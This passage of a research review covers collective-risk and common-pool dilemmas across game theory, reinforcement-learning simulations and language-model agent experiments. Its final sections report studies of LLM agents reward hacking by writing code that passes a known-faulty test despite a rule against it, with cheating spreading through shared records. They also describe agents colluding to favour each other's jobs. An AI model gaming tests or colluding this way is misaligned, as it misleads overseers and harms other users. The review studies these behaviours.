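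When the three types started in equal numbers, the adaptive type took over in more than a third of cases only if the fee was low and the tolerance was moderate, with about 0.5 working best. But adaptive agents helped their groups only if their tolerance was low. Compared with a population without adaptive agents, more groups had enough contributors when the tolerance was 0.2, and fewer did when it was 0.6 or 0.8. At high tolerances, a higher fee increased contributions because it drove out agents that mostly used what they learned to avoid contributing.

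The tolerance that spreads best therefore differs from the one that protects the group best. With this model's group size and costs, an agent cannot gain by contributing when the risk is below about 0.29, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.2 sometimes pays to learn the risk and then contributes at a loss.

The model also assumes that an agent learns the exact risk by paying the fee. If a disaster has a probability of one in a thousand, an agent would need a lot of data to estimate that probability even roughly.

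### What could replace experience

Telling people the odds is one substitute, and it more than doubled the share of students who took the certain loss in a study by Hertwig and colleagues. The benefit may not last once people gain experience. When people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they preferred the certain loss at first but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

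Warnings can also narrow the range of an unknown threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute over ten rounds towards a target that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The average target was $120 throughout. Without a warning, 30% of groups contributed that much, compared with 40% after the vague warning, 70% after the precise one and 90% when the target was known from the start.

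With ten groups per condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, but the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning reached the $132 that would have made them safe.

In Diekert's example with ten agents and a discount factor of 0.8, a threshold would still help agents coordinate if they could locate it without risk. They already know that 30 units are safe, and no agent gains by exceeding a known threshold of more than about 29 units if the others stay within it. Knowing the threshold would therefore create an equilibrium with no risk of ruin, although the aggressive equilibrium would still exist. Without that knowledge, the cautious equilibrium carries an 88% risk of ruin.

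A simulator lets agents learn from disasters without real harm. In the rare-disaster example, 10,000 simulated careless rounds would include about ten disasters. But the designer has to set the probability of disaster in a careless round. Care is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.0005, so a designer who guesses 0.0004 when the true value is 0.001 would train the agents to be careless.

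Near misses are useful for learning because they are more common than disasters. Suppose that 2% of careless rounds end in a near miss or a disaster, and that one in twenty of these is a disaster. After 500 careless rounds, an agent would have about ten such events to learn from. But an ordinary learner would treat a near miss as a success, because it receives the same reward of 1 as after any other careless round. A designer could instead replace the real loss in training with a penalty of 100 for every near miss or disaster. The average penalty would still be 2 per careless round, but the agent would receive it twenty times as often.

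Agents can learn from incident reports about disasters that their own system has not had. If ten similar systems fail independently and their users exchange reports, the chance that nobody knows of a disaster after 500 careless rounds on each system is 0.7%, compared with 61% for a single system. The reports have to include the number of uneventful rounds, since one disaster in 500 rounds justifies more caution than one in 50,000. Agents that use the reports no longer learn only from their own experience, and somebody has to collect the reports, but the collector needs no power to punish anyone.

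## Simulations with independent reinforcement learners

In a simulation, researchers can run independent learners until their behaviour settles and count how often the group avoids the danger.

### Rich and poor contributors

Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, simulated 200 agents that met in random groups of six to play a collective-risk dilemma. Each agent gave either a tenth of its wealth or nothing. If a group missed its target, its members lost 70% of their remaining wealth with probability *r*. When all agents were equally wealthy, three contributors were enough to meet the target. In the unequal version, a fifth of the agents held half the wealth, so one rich agent's contribution covered 83% of the target and one poor agent's covered about a fifth. One rich and one poor contributor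 could meet the target together, but a group with no rich members needed five of its six to contribute.

The agents saw only their own acts and payoffs. They learned by the Roth–Erev rule, which economists designed to describe how people learn in games. An agent keeps a score for each act and favours the act with the higher score. After each game it adds its payoff to the score of the act it used, and both scores shrink by 0.1%. Training lasted 2.5 million games, or about 75,000 per agent.

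Rich agents learned to contribute in 60% to 80% of games and poor agents in 40% to 50%. The unequal population contributed about as much in total as the equal one, but its groups missed the target up to twice as often because the contributions were spread unevenly across groups. About a quarter of groups had no rich member. At a risk of 0.3, poor agents contributed 41% of the time, and only 4.5% of these all-poor groups reached the target.

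Group size changes this result. At the same risk, a follow-up paper, *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022), found that success among equally wealthy agents fell from 85% in pairs to about 40% in groups of twenty. In the unequal population, it stayed near 50% at every group size. Larger all-poor groups did worse, but they were also rarer, since a large random group usually includes somebody rich. Inequality therefore hurt small groups and slightly helped the largest ones. When the risk was high, it also led to further inequality, because the poor suffered most of the disasters and ended up with a smaller share of the wealth than they started with.

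### Why agents at low risk stop contributing

*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) simulates agents who are equally wealthy but face different risks if their group misses its target. Half face a risk above the average, and half face one below it by the same amount. With the average held at 0.5, fewer groups reached the target as the gap between the two risks widened. Low-risk agents cut their contributions by more than high-risk agents raised theirs.

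The payoffs explain the cuts. These agents value wealth by its logarithm, so a contribution lowers that value by 0.105 and a disaster lowers it by 1.204. As in the equilibrium analysis, one member's contribution decides the outcome for a group like this at most 35% of the time. For an agent whose own risk is 0.1, a contribution therefore prevents an expected loss of at most 0.1 × 0.35 × 1.204 = 0.042, less than half of the 0.105 it gives up. The agent learns this without calculating it, because it loses less on average in the games where it gives nothing, and its scores come to reflect that. Below a personal risk of about 0.25, an agent gives up more by contributing than it can expect to save, however the others behave.

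Even if the exposed agents contributed every time and nobody else did, about a third of random groups would still fail because those groups would contain fewer than three exposed members.

The exposed agents contributed much less than that because of the learning rule. Every payoff in this game is zero or a loss, so using an act can only lower that act's score. An agent that mostly withholds keeps lowering the score for withholding until contributing looks better, and the reverse happens when it mostly contributes. Its behaviour settles where the two acts bring the same total loss. If contributing loses 0.33 per game on average and withholding loses 0.58, the agent contributes about 63% of the time, although it would maximise its payoff by always contributing.

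Averaging over the randomness in this rule gives the following results for an average risk of 0.5. They match the pattern that Merhej and colleagues describe, including the steepest drop at the end.

| Risk to exposed agents | Risk to the others | Exposed agents contribute | The others contribute | Groups that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | 57% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 61% | 49% | 75% |
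| 0.9 | 0.1 | 63% | 33% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 58% | 3% | 27% |

Agents at no risk lose nothing by withholding, so they almost stop contributing. Many groups then fall short, and the contributions of the agents who are at risk are often wasted. Those agents also contribute slightly less.

In one case in the follow-up on wealth, the agents differed in how likely they believed a disaster to be. The true risk was 0.1, but half the agents learned as if it were 0.2 and half as if it were zero. Merhej and colleagues report contribution rates of about 45% and 3% respectively, and the same calculation gives these rates too. Contributing doesn't raise an agent's expected payoff at a risk of 0.2, so the 45% comes from the learning rule and isn't evidence that the agents benefited from being careful.

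This casts doubt on the exposure study's suggestion that learning in large populations helps agents escape the equilibrium in which nobody contributes, perhaps because many agents change their behaviour at once. The learning rule offers a simpler explanation, since it never lets an agent settle on an act that keeps producing losses. Merhej and colleagues also state that a single agent would always gain by withholding. With their payoffs, this is false when everyone's risk is 0.5, because a contribution then costs 0.105 and prevents an expected loss of about 0.16.

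Mistaken beliefs did less lasting damage than unequal wealth. When agents with high and low estimates of the danger mixed freely, both kinds kept similar shares of their wealth. When agents mostly met others who shared their estimate, those who underestimated the danger fell behind. When the rich overestimated the risk and the poor underestimated it, the effects of wealth and belief did not simply add together. As the beliefs moved further apart, their effect became much larger than that of wealth.

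### Uncertain targets and unfamiliar partners

*Modeling behavioral experiments on uncertainty and cooperation with population-based reinforcement learning* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2021) simulated fifty agents using a form of Q-learning. The agents played in random groups of six over ten rounds, each giving 0, 1 or 2 units per round from an endowment of 20 towards a group target of 60. They received their payoff only at the end of the game and applied it to every choice they had made.

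Almost no group succeeded when the risk was below 0.5, and nearly all did when it was well above 0.7. This fits the cut-off from the equilibrium analysis, but average payoffs were lowest between these two levels, because agents contributed towards targets that their groups often missed. Larger groups needed a higher risk before they coordinated.

At high risk, uncertainty about either the target or the number of rounds lowered success. An uncertain target had the same effect among Barrett and Dannenberg's students. Both kinds of uncertainty also led fewer agents to give exactly their fair share and more to give too much or too little. Allowing agents more than two sizes of contribution helped when the risk was about one half.

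After training, Fernández Domingos and colleagues stopped the learning and mixed agents from separately trained populations. Agents that had trained in populations of 50 still did well. Agents that had always trained with the same five partners did markedly worse with strangers, even at high risk. They had learned to fit in with particular partners, which would not have been apparent from testing them only within their original group.

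The study's agents choose their contributions based only on the round number and cannot see what anyone gave, so they cannot reciprocate. When the length of the game was uncertain, some agents appeared to adjust their contributions to what the others had just given, which the researchers interpret as reciprocity. This pattern must instead come from shared timing, such as everyone giving more in the early rounds. The published algorithm also scores agents using the success rate of all the groups in a training step, which an independent learner would not know.

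### Airlines that adjust their screening

*Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games* (Kearns and Ortiz, 2003) reports an early simulation of interdependent security based on real traffic data. As a stand-in for transferred bags, it used counts of how often passengers changed between each pair of 122 airlines, taken from 35,362 flight reservations made on one day in August 2002. The other numbers were illustrative. An airline without screening had a 1% chance of a disaster from its own bags, and a disaster cost about 110 times as much as full screening.

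With these numbers, an airline gains by screening as long as other airlines' bags expose it to less than a 10% chance of disaster. Each simulated airline started at a random level of screening and repeatedly adjusted it in whichever direction lowered its expected cost. The smaller airlines, from the 34th busiest down, quickly reached full screening. The thirteen busiest quickly stopped screening because they took in so many transferred bags. Those in the middle changed slowly and sometimes reversed direction before settling on full screening or none.

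Kearns and Ortiz then fixed the three busiest airlines at full screening. All the others ended at full screening too, whatever level they started at. The change spread in stages. The fifth-busiest airline, for example, first settled at no screening and moved only after several others had. A few large participants can therefore decide the outcome for everyone if they pass on most of the danger.

Each of these airlines follows the slope of a cost formula that includes every other airline's screening level and transfer rate, so they are not fully learners. An airline that learned from its own disasters would need tens of thousands of unscreened periods to distinguish a 1% risk per period from a 0.9% risk. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the structure of the traffic than about learning from experience.

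### Collapse and recovery among harvesters

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studied the problem in a small video-game world. Twelve agents walked around a map collecting apples, which regrew faster where more apples were left nearby. If the agents stripped a patch completely, nothing grew there for the rest of the episode, which lasted about 1,000 steps. The apples are a common-pool resource, but a patch also resembles a shared system that fails once use passes a threshold.

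Each agent saw only the part of the map around it and trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from images. Agents could also fire a beam that removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change the points of either the shooter or the target.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve together went through three phases:

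- For about 900 episodes, they were poor at finding apples, so apples stayed plentiful and total harvests were high. They found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it.
- They then became efficient enough to strip the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as much as they had at the start, when they were acting at random.
- From about episode 1,500, they learned to shoot rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were plentiful too. Harvests recovered to slightly above their original level.

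The recovery came from shooting rather than restraint. Agents that were out of the game could not harvest, so shooting reduced the number of harvesters to a level the map could support. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. When only one of the twelve could shoot, it took over a small territory, kept others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map.

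Exclusion made the harvest unequal. On maps divided by walls, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples for a long time, and on one map the others never caught up. On maps where territories were harder to defend, learning first gave no such advantage. The agents also ended up with more conflict than was best for the group. Late in training, a policy that used the beam earned more than one that did not, whatever the others chose, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. The average harvest would have been highest if only five had used it.

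Perolat and colleagues concluded that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues later used the same harvesting game in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), and they describe the three phases as typical. But they warn that agents pursuing their own rewards in such games can also over-exploit the resource or end up in lasting conflict, and that the outcome is very sensitive to how the agents' behaviours interact.

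In *SocialJax* (2025), a set of simulated environments that includes similar harvesting games, learners rewarded for their own returns again mostly became selfish, and often earned less than learners that all received the group's total. Caftory and colleagues also improved group outcomes by rewarding every agent with a single reward model trained on comparisons of whole episodes. Both methods replace the individual reward that makes the problem hard, and somebody has to impose the new reward on all the agents.

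### When agents explore separately

*Kant-Q* (2026) uses a fishing simulation to show that outcomes can depend heavily on how agents explore. A lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and the fish left after each month's catch double in quantity, up to that limit. Agents that each take 10 tons a month can continue indefinitely. The learning method is named after Kant because it looks for the act that would be best if everyone did the same.

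| Number of agents | How they explored in training | Months the lake lasted, out of 12 | Total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Together | 12.0 | 120 tons |
| 5 | Separately | 5.4 | 50 tons |
| 200 | Together | 12.0 | 120 tons |
| 200 | Separately | 1.0 | 20 tons |

The method learns from steps in which all the agents choose the same action. Agents that explore separately almost never do this, so their estimates barely improve in a million steps. Their failure therefore results from this method and doesn't show that independent learners in general would empty the lake. The success of agents that explore together is equally limited as evidence that independent learners can come to act carefully, because agents need a shared signal to try the same action at the same time.

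### What carries over to other learners

Some of these results depend mostly on the game rather than on how the agents learn. Agents at low risk will come to contribute less under any learning rule that responds to average payoffs, because they lose more by contributing than they save. A group of six poor agents needs five contributors regardless of how its members learn.

Other results depend on details that seem unimportant. Suppose every agent in the Merhej simulations also received a bonus of 2 after each game, whatever happened. The incentives would not change, but every payoff would now be positive, so using an act would raise its score instead of lowering it. Agents would soon repeat whichever act they tried first, and the steady mixture of contributing and withholding would disappear. A Q-learner would be unaffected in the long run, because the bonus would raise its estimates for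 both acts equally. A simulated contribution rate is therefore hard to apply to real agents unless it holds under different learning rules and reward scales.

The amount of practice is also unrealistic. The agents in the simulations by Fernández Domingos and colleagues played over a million games each, and those in the Merhej simulations went through thousands of disasters at the higher risk levels. Both studies report results only after the agents have finished learning. Agents on a real shared system might see one disaster or none, so they would still be at the very start of that learning.

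Nearly all of these agents also begin with no knowledge of the danger. The harvesters had plenty at first because they were bad at harvesting, and they later had to strip the map hundreds of times before they changed their behaviour. An agent built on a language model has already been trained on text about exhausted fisheries and overloaded power grids, so it may be careful from its first move, or it may be able to take as much as possible from the start.

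## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model stays fixed while it plays a shared-risk game. Its developer has already trained it on vast amounts of text and on answers that people preferred. In each round, the agent receives a prompt with the rules and usually a record of earlier moves, and replies with a move. Earlier rounds affect its choices only through the text in the prompt, so an agent that starts a new conversation goes back to the habits it had before the game.

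A language-model agent that acts carefully may have learned to do so in training, before the experiment began. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses the word "default" for contributions that stay much the same whatever the risk. When incentives favour care, a careful default looks the same as a response to those incentives, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing the incentives and checking whether the agents' behaviour changes.

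### Five models at eleven levels of risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports 3,950 games of the six-player dilemma analysed earlier, in which each player holds 40 units and an equal share of the target is 20. The games used one model from each of five companies. In the main experiment, six copies of one model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average given at zero risk | Games that met the target | Average expected payoff |
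|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

A group that gave nothing below a risk of one half and met the target exactly above it would average 25.5. None of the models did this. All except Grok gave about the fair share at every positive risk, and their average contributions differed by at most 0.2 units between the low and high risk levels. Four of the five gave about as much at zero risk as at any other level, although contributions helped nobody there because there was no loss to prevent.

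The success rates don't show how differently the models behaved. Gemini and Grok both met the target every time, but Grok's agents kept contributing after the target had been reached. Qwen's agents gave 2 units round after round until the last, when almost all of them gave nothing. Every failed Qwen group would have met the target if its members had repeated their previous move.

In separate calls that did not affect the game, the researchers also asked one agent in each group whether giving 2 every round and meeting the target had a higher average payoff than giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but they gave almost the same amount at low and high risk.

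### Habit or fear of loss

Strong risk aversion could also produce flat contributions, because a disaster leaves an agent with nothing. Suppose an agent's satisfaction grows with its money raised to a power *a*, where a smaller *a* means stronger risk aversion. If the rest of the group is giving its share, the agent prefers a certain 20 to a gamble on 40 when

$$r > 1 - 2^{-a}$$

The square-root case from the equilibrium analysis is *a* = 0.5. With *a* = 0.15, the cut-off falls just below 0.10, so the agent would contribute at every positive risk level in the experiment. It could answer the questions about average payoffs correctly and still prefer to contribute, so the gap between the models' answers and their actions is weak evidence of a fixed habit.

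Giving at zero risk is better evidence because it always loses money. Giving also loses money once the pool is full or can no longer reach the target. To measure this, the researchers grouped each model with five scripted partners. Partners who always give 4 fill the pool by the sixth round without the model's help, and partners who always give 0 make the target unreachable.

| Model | Wasted after settlement, partners give 0 | Wasted after settlement, partners give 4 |
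|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Risk aversion cannot explain what Qwen and Grok did in either test, though some of the waste may come from poor arithmetic because the prompt did not show a running total. Claude and Gemini stopped giving when the outcome was settled, so only their giving at zero risk counts against risk aversion as an explanation. Neither test counts against it for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose behavior in self-play looked much like that of a very cautious agent.

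The wording of the prompt matters here too. In the standard version, the researchers called the pool a "climate account", wrote that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. They never stated what the player should want. Deleting the hints lowered no model's average contribution, and most models still gave at zero risk after the researchers replaced the moral language with neutral words. Play changed more when they added an instruction that only the agent's own final cash mattered:

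| Model | Given at zero risk | Given at risk 0.1 | Given at risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving when there was nothing to protect. They may therefore have contributed at zero risk earlier because they made a reasonable guess about an unstated goal. An agent that reads that its group "must" reach a target could take reaching it to be the task. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving the fair share at high risk. The researchers tested only one phrasing of the goal, and only in groups of copies of the same model.

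Other changes to the prompt's wording may have little effect. In a different social dilemma, *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models divided into self-interested and altruistic types, and this division held under every version of the prompt. It concluded that these tendencies belong to the models themselves. That conclusion fits Grok, which gave nearly everything under almost any wording, better than it fits Claude or Gemini.

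### One partner who misses a payment

The models adjusted to their partners. In games with partners who always gave the same amount, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model except Grok gave. The level of risk, including its interaction with the kind of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for an agent that always chose the most profitable reply. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the optimal amount was also the fair share.

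A group that gives exactly its fair share has no margin for error. When a mixed group entered the last round needing one more fair share from every agent, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini gave nothing in 0.1%. Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent met it in only 11 of 30 games. When the risk is high, the missed payment also hurts Qwen, as with the cut from 20 to 18 in the equilibrium analysis.

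Groups of Claude agents gave slightly more than they needed to and could still succeed with a Qwen agent among them. A single Grok agent gave enough for five Qwen agents to succeed in most games. But partners that gave a lot also led others to give less. GPT-5.6 Luna's average contribution fell to 10.5 when it played with five Grok agents. A model's success among copies of itself is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when another company's model joins the group.

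### When users switch to whatever earns more

Even if no model learns during play, the mix of models can change because users drop those that earn little. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses the payoffs from its games to calculate how the mix would change, assuming that agents tend to copy higher earners.

In a population of six, where all the agents form one group, selection favoured Qwen because it gave the least relative to its partners. At a risk of 0.9, the models that selection favoured met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of thirty, with groups of six drawn at random, selection still favoured Qwen at low risk but favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The shift to Gemini already appeared with seven or eight agents.

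The same cut from 20 to 18 shows why population size matters. At a risk of 0.9, the agent that makes the cut expects 2.2 and the rest of its group expect 2, so in a population of six the others copy it. In a population of thirty, each other agent shares a group with it only 5 times in 29, so the others average about 16.9 and have no reason to copy an agent that earns 2.2.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached a more discouraging result about size. They had three models write strategies in words and then turn them into programs, so that hundreds of agents could play without querying a model every round. They prompted for a selfish attitude in half of the 9,216 strategies and a collective attitude in the other half. In their version of the collective-risk dilemma, contributing costs 1 per round, and everyone receives 2 if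 at least half the group contributes.

They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The welfare scores below run from 0% for the worst possible group outcome to 100% for the best.

| Game | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
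| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, the large groups' score of 23% was no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. The lowest possible score goes to a group that falls one contributor short, because all its contributions are wasted.

The two selection results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* keeps groups at six members and enlarges the population around them, so the rest of the population can follow the example of successful groups. Willis and colleagues keep the population at 512 and enlarge the groups. If half the users have a collective attitude, the chance that a collective agent's three partners in a group of four all share it is one in eight. In a group of 64, the partners practically never all share it,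 so there is no group of careful agents whose better results others could follow. Users in Willis and colleagues' experiment could also choose openly selfish instructions, whereas the selection among five models used one standard prompt.

Selection between groups can help more directly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which prompts evolved among language-model agents. The agents ended up defecting when individual success determined which prompts survived, but the prompts stayed cooperative when survival depended on group success. Group selection of this kind requires somebody to compare the groups' results and replace the worse groups, which agents that watch only their own rewards cannot do.

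*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias towards cooperation persisted under selection among twelve strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with results from larger populations and leaves open whether scale or the form of selection explains the difference. A third possibility is that the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two players, so an agent can withhold cooperation from just the partner that cheated. In a group of 64, withholding cooperation would hurt everyone else as well.

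### A reserve that nobody tells the agents how to share

Groups of language-model agents have a worse record with shared resources. An early test was GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' 2024 simulation of a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that most groups failed to preserve the resource. Its own experiment shows when such failures begin and whether the agents could have avoided them.

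Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with 7.25 kWh of spare energy by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. After using its own battery, each user still needed 2.75 kWh, or 11 kWh for all four. It could draw this from a shared reserve, switch off some of its flexible demand or fall back on the utility grid. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. If *S* is the amount in it and *r* sets the speed of renewal, it gained

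$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{60}\right)$$

each day, with a peak of 15*r* when half full. The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the whole group had later. Agents could see the level of the reserve but could not communicate or see what others had drawn.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the renewal rate in the main part of their 180 runs. The table shows how far, on average, the reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest.

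| Peak renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could supply everything they needed. In the scarcest of these conditions, need exceeded renewal by 1.83 kWh per round, so cutting night-time use by about a twentieth would have kept the reserve steady at first. If the agents had drawn the full 11 kWh every night, the reserve would have renewed more slowly as it emptied and run out around the tenth night, ignoring wear. The agents took longer than that, but 29 of 30 groups emptied it within 24 rounds. They needed more than 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the run, so they bore the consequences of their early overuse themselves.

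Self-interested agents need not deplete the reserve. The researchers calculated how agents that maximise their own service would manage the same reserve. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 preserved it at every renewal rate, while those with a factor of 0.90 depleted it about as badly as Grok did. The model groups' results fell within the range calculated for discount factors from about 0.90 to 0.92. The models do not necessarily discount the future at that rate, since they may have misunderstood how the reserve renews, planned only a few steps ahead, or expected the others to drain it anyway.

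Models in the collective-risk dilemma gave a fair share even when it was pointless, while models in the energy game drained a reserve they needed. An instruction to look after themselves is not enough to explain the difference, because Claude and Gemini still gave 20 at a risk of 0.1 when told that only their own cash mattered. The different task is a more likely reason. In the collective-risk dilemma, an agent can find the careful contribution by dividing the target by the number of players and rounds. In the energy game, it has to work out a safe level of use from a changing reserve, and the prompt doesn't give a total that it could split equally. The models also differed between the studies, so this remains a conjecture until someone reruns the energy game with a stated limit.

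### Does more reasoning help?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, free-rode in public goods games more than ordinary models did. Agents in the study could choose whether to join an institution that allowed sanctions, and most reasoning models stayed out. The two kinds of model therefore differed partly in which rules they chose, as well as in how willing they were to contribute under given rules.

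Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) did not find the same pattern in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They ran 41 open-weight models through six games, including a ten-player collective-risk dilemma, and scored each group on a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is selfish play. Reasoning variants were 0.02 further from the group optimum, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. That interval is too wide to rule out a real effect, since a tenfold increase in model size moved the score only about 0.06 closer to the optimum. Agents also played closer to the optimum when prompted to think about what the others were thinking, but asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference.

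Kumar and colleagues' models were further from the optimum in the collective-risk dilemma than in most of the other games, which seems to conflict with the steady fair shares reported in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. But players could give up to 10 units per round when about 1 each was enough, so a large distance may reflect excessive giving as much as free-riding. Kumar and colleagues also tested only a risk of one half, so their results cannot show whether the models would have given less at a lower risk.

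In the energy game, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. Reasoning can help an agent foresee the later loss from a careless act, but it can also help the agent recognize when carelessness is the better choice. In *CoopEval*, a comparison presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas whether or not they used reasoning. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting leads to no later loss that an agent could foresee by reasoning.

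### How carelessness spreads between agents

Interaction can also make agents less careful than they would be alone. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that it can magnify individual models' biases or overturn their preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Two agents could end up moving each other's jobs forward and delaying everyone else's without being told to collude. Adding warnings or fairness rules to the prompt was often not enough when the unfair strategy still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment enforced the rules.

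Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how one agent's misconduct affects others. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code that singled out the test's inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

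This is not a shared-risk game, because one agent's cheating did not reduce what another earned. The agents did share a record of each other's work, though, and a cheat in that record changed how the others behaved. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted to different degrees:

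| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's initial cheating rate of 44% came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with nothing in the record, that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The agents apparently took it as permission to cheat, although their instructions still prohibited cheating. This short statement about what counts as success affected them far more than a change in the probability of disaster affected the agents in the collective-risk dilemma.

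Agents often copied a cheat even after it was rejected. When the record showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows agents working code that passes the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

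Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In these tests, an honest agent warned in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade cheating. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. In groups where nobody had labelled the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

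To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the rate in that later round was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Seeing six honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating, from zero to 14%, so copying was not the only cause.

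The change in behaviour mostly lasted only as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem with an empty record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These bad habits disappear with the text that caused them, but so would any careful habits agents had learned from one another. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which studied agents divided into arbitrarily named groups, also found that a group's visible actions can matter more than its members' statements. After agents had turned on a member of their own group, a sign of the group's norm repaired the breach, but an apology from the offenders did not.

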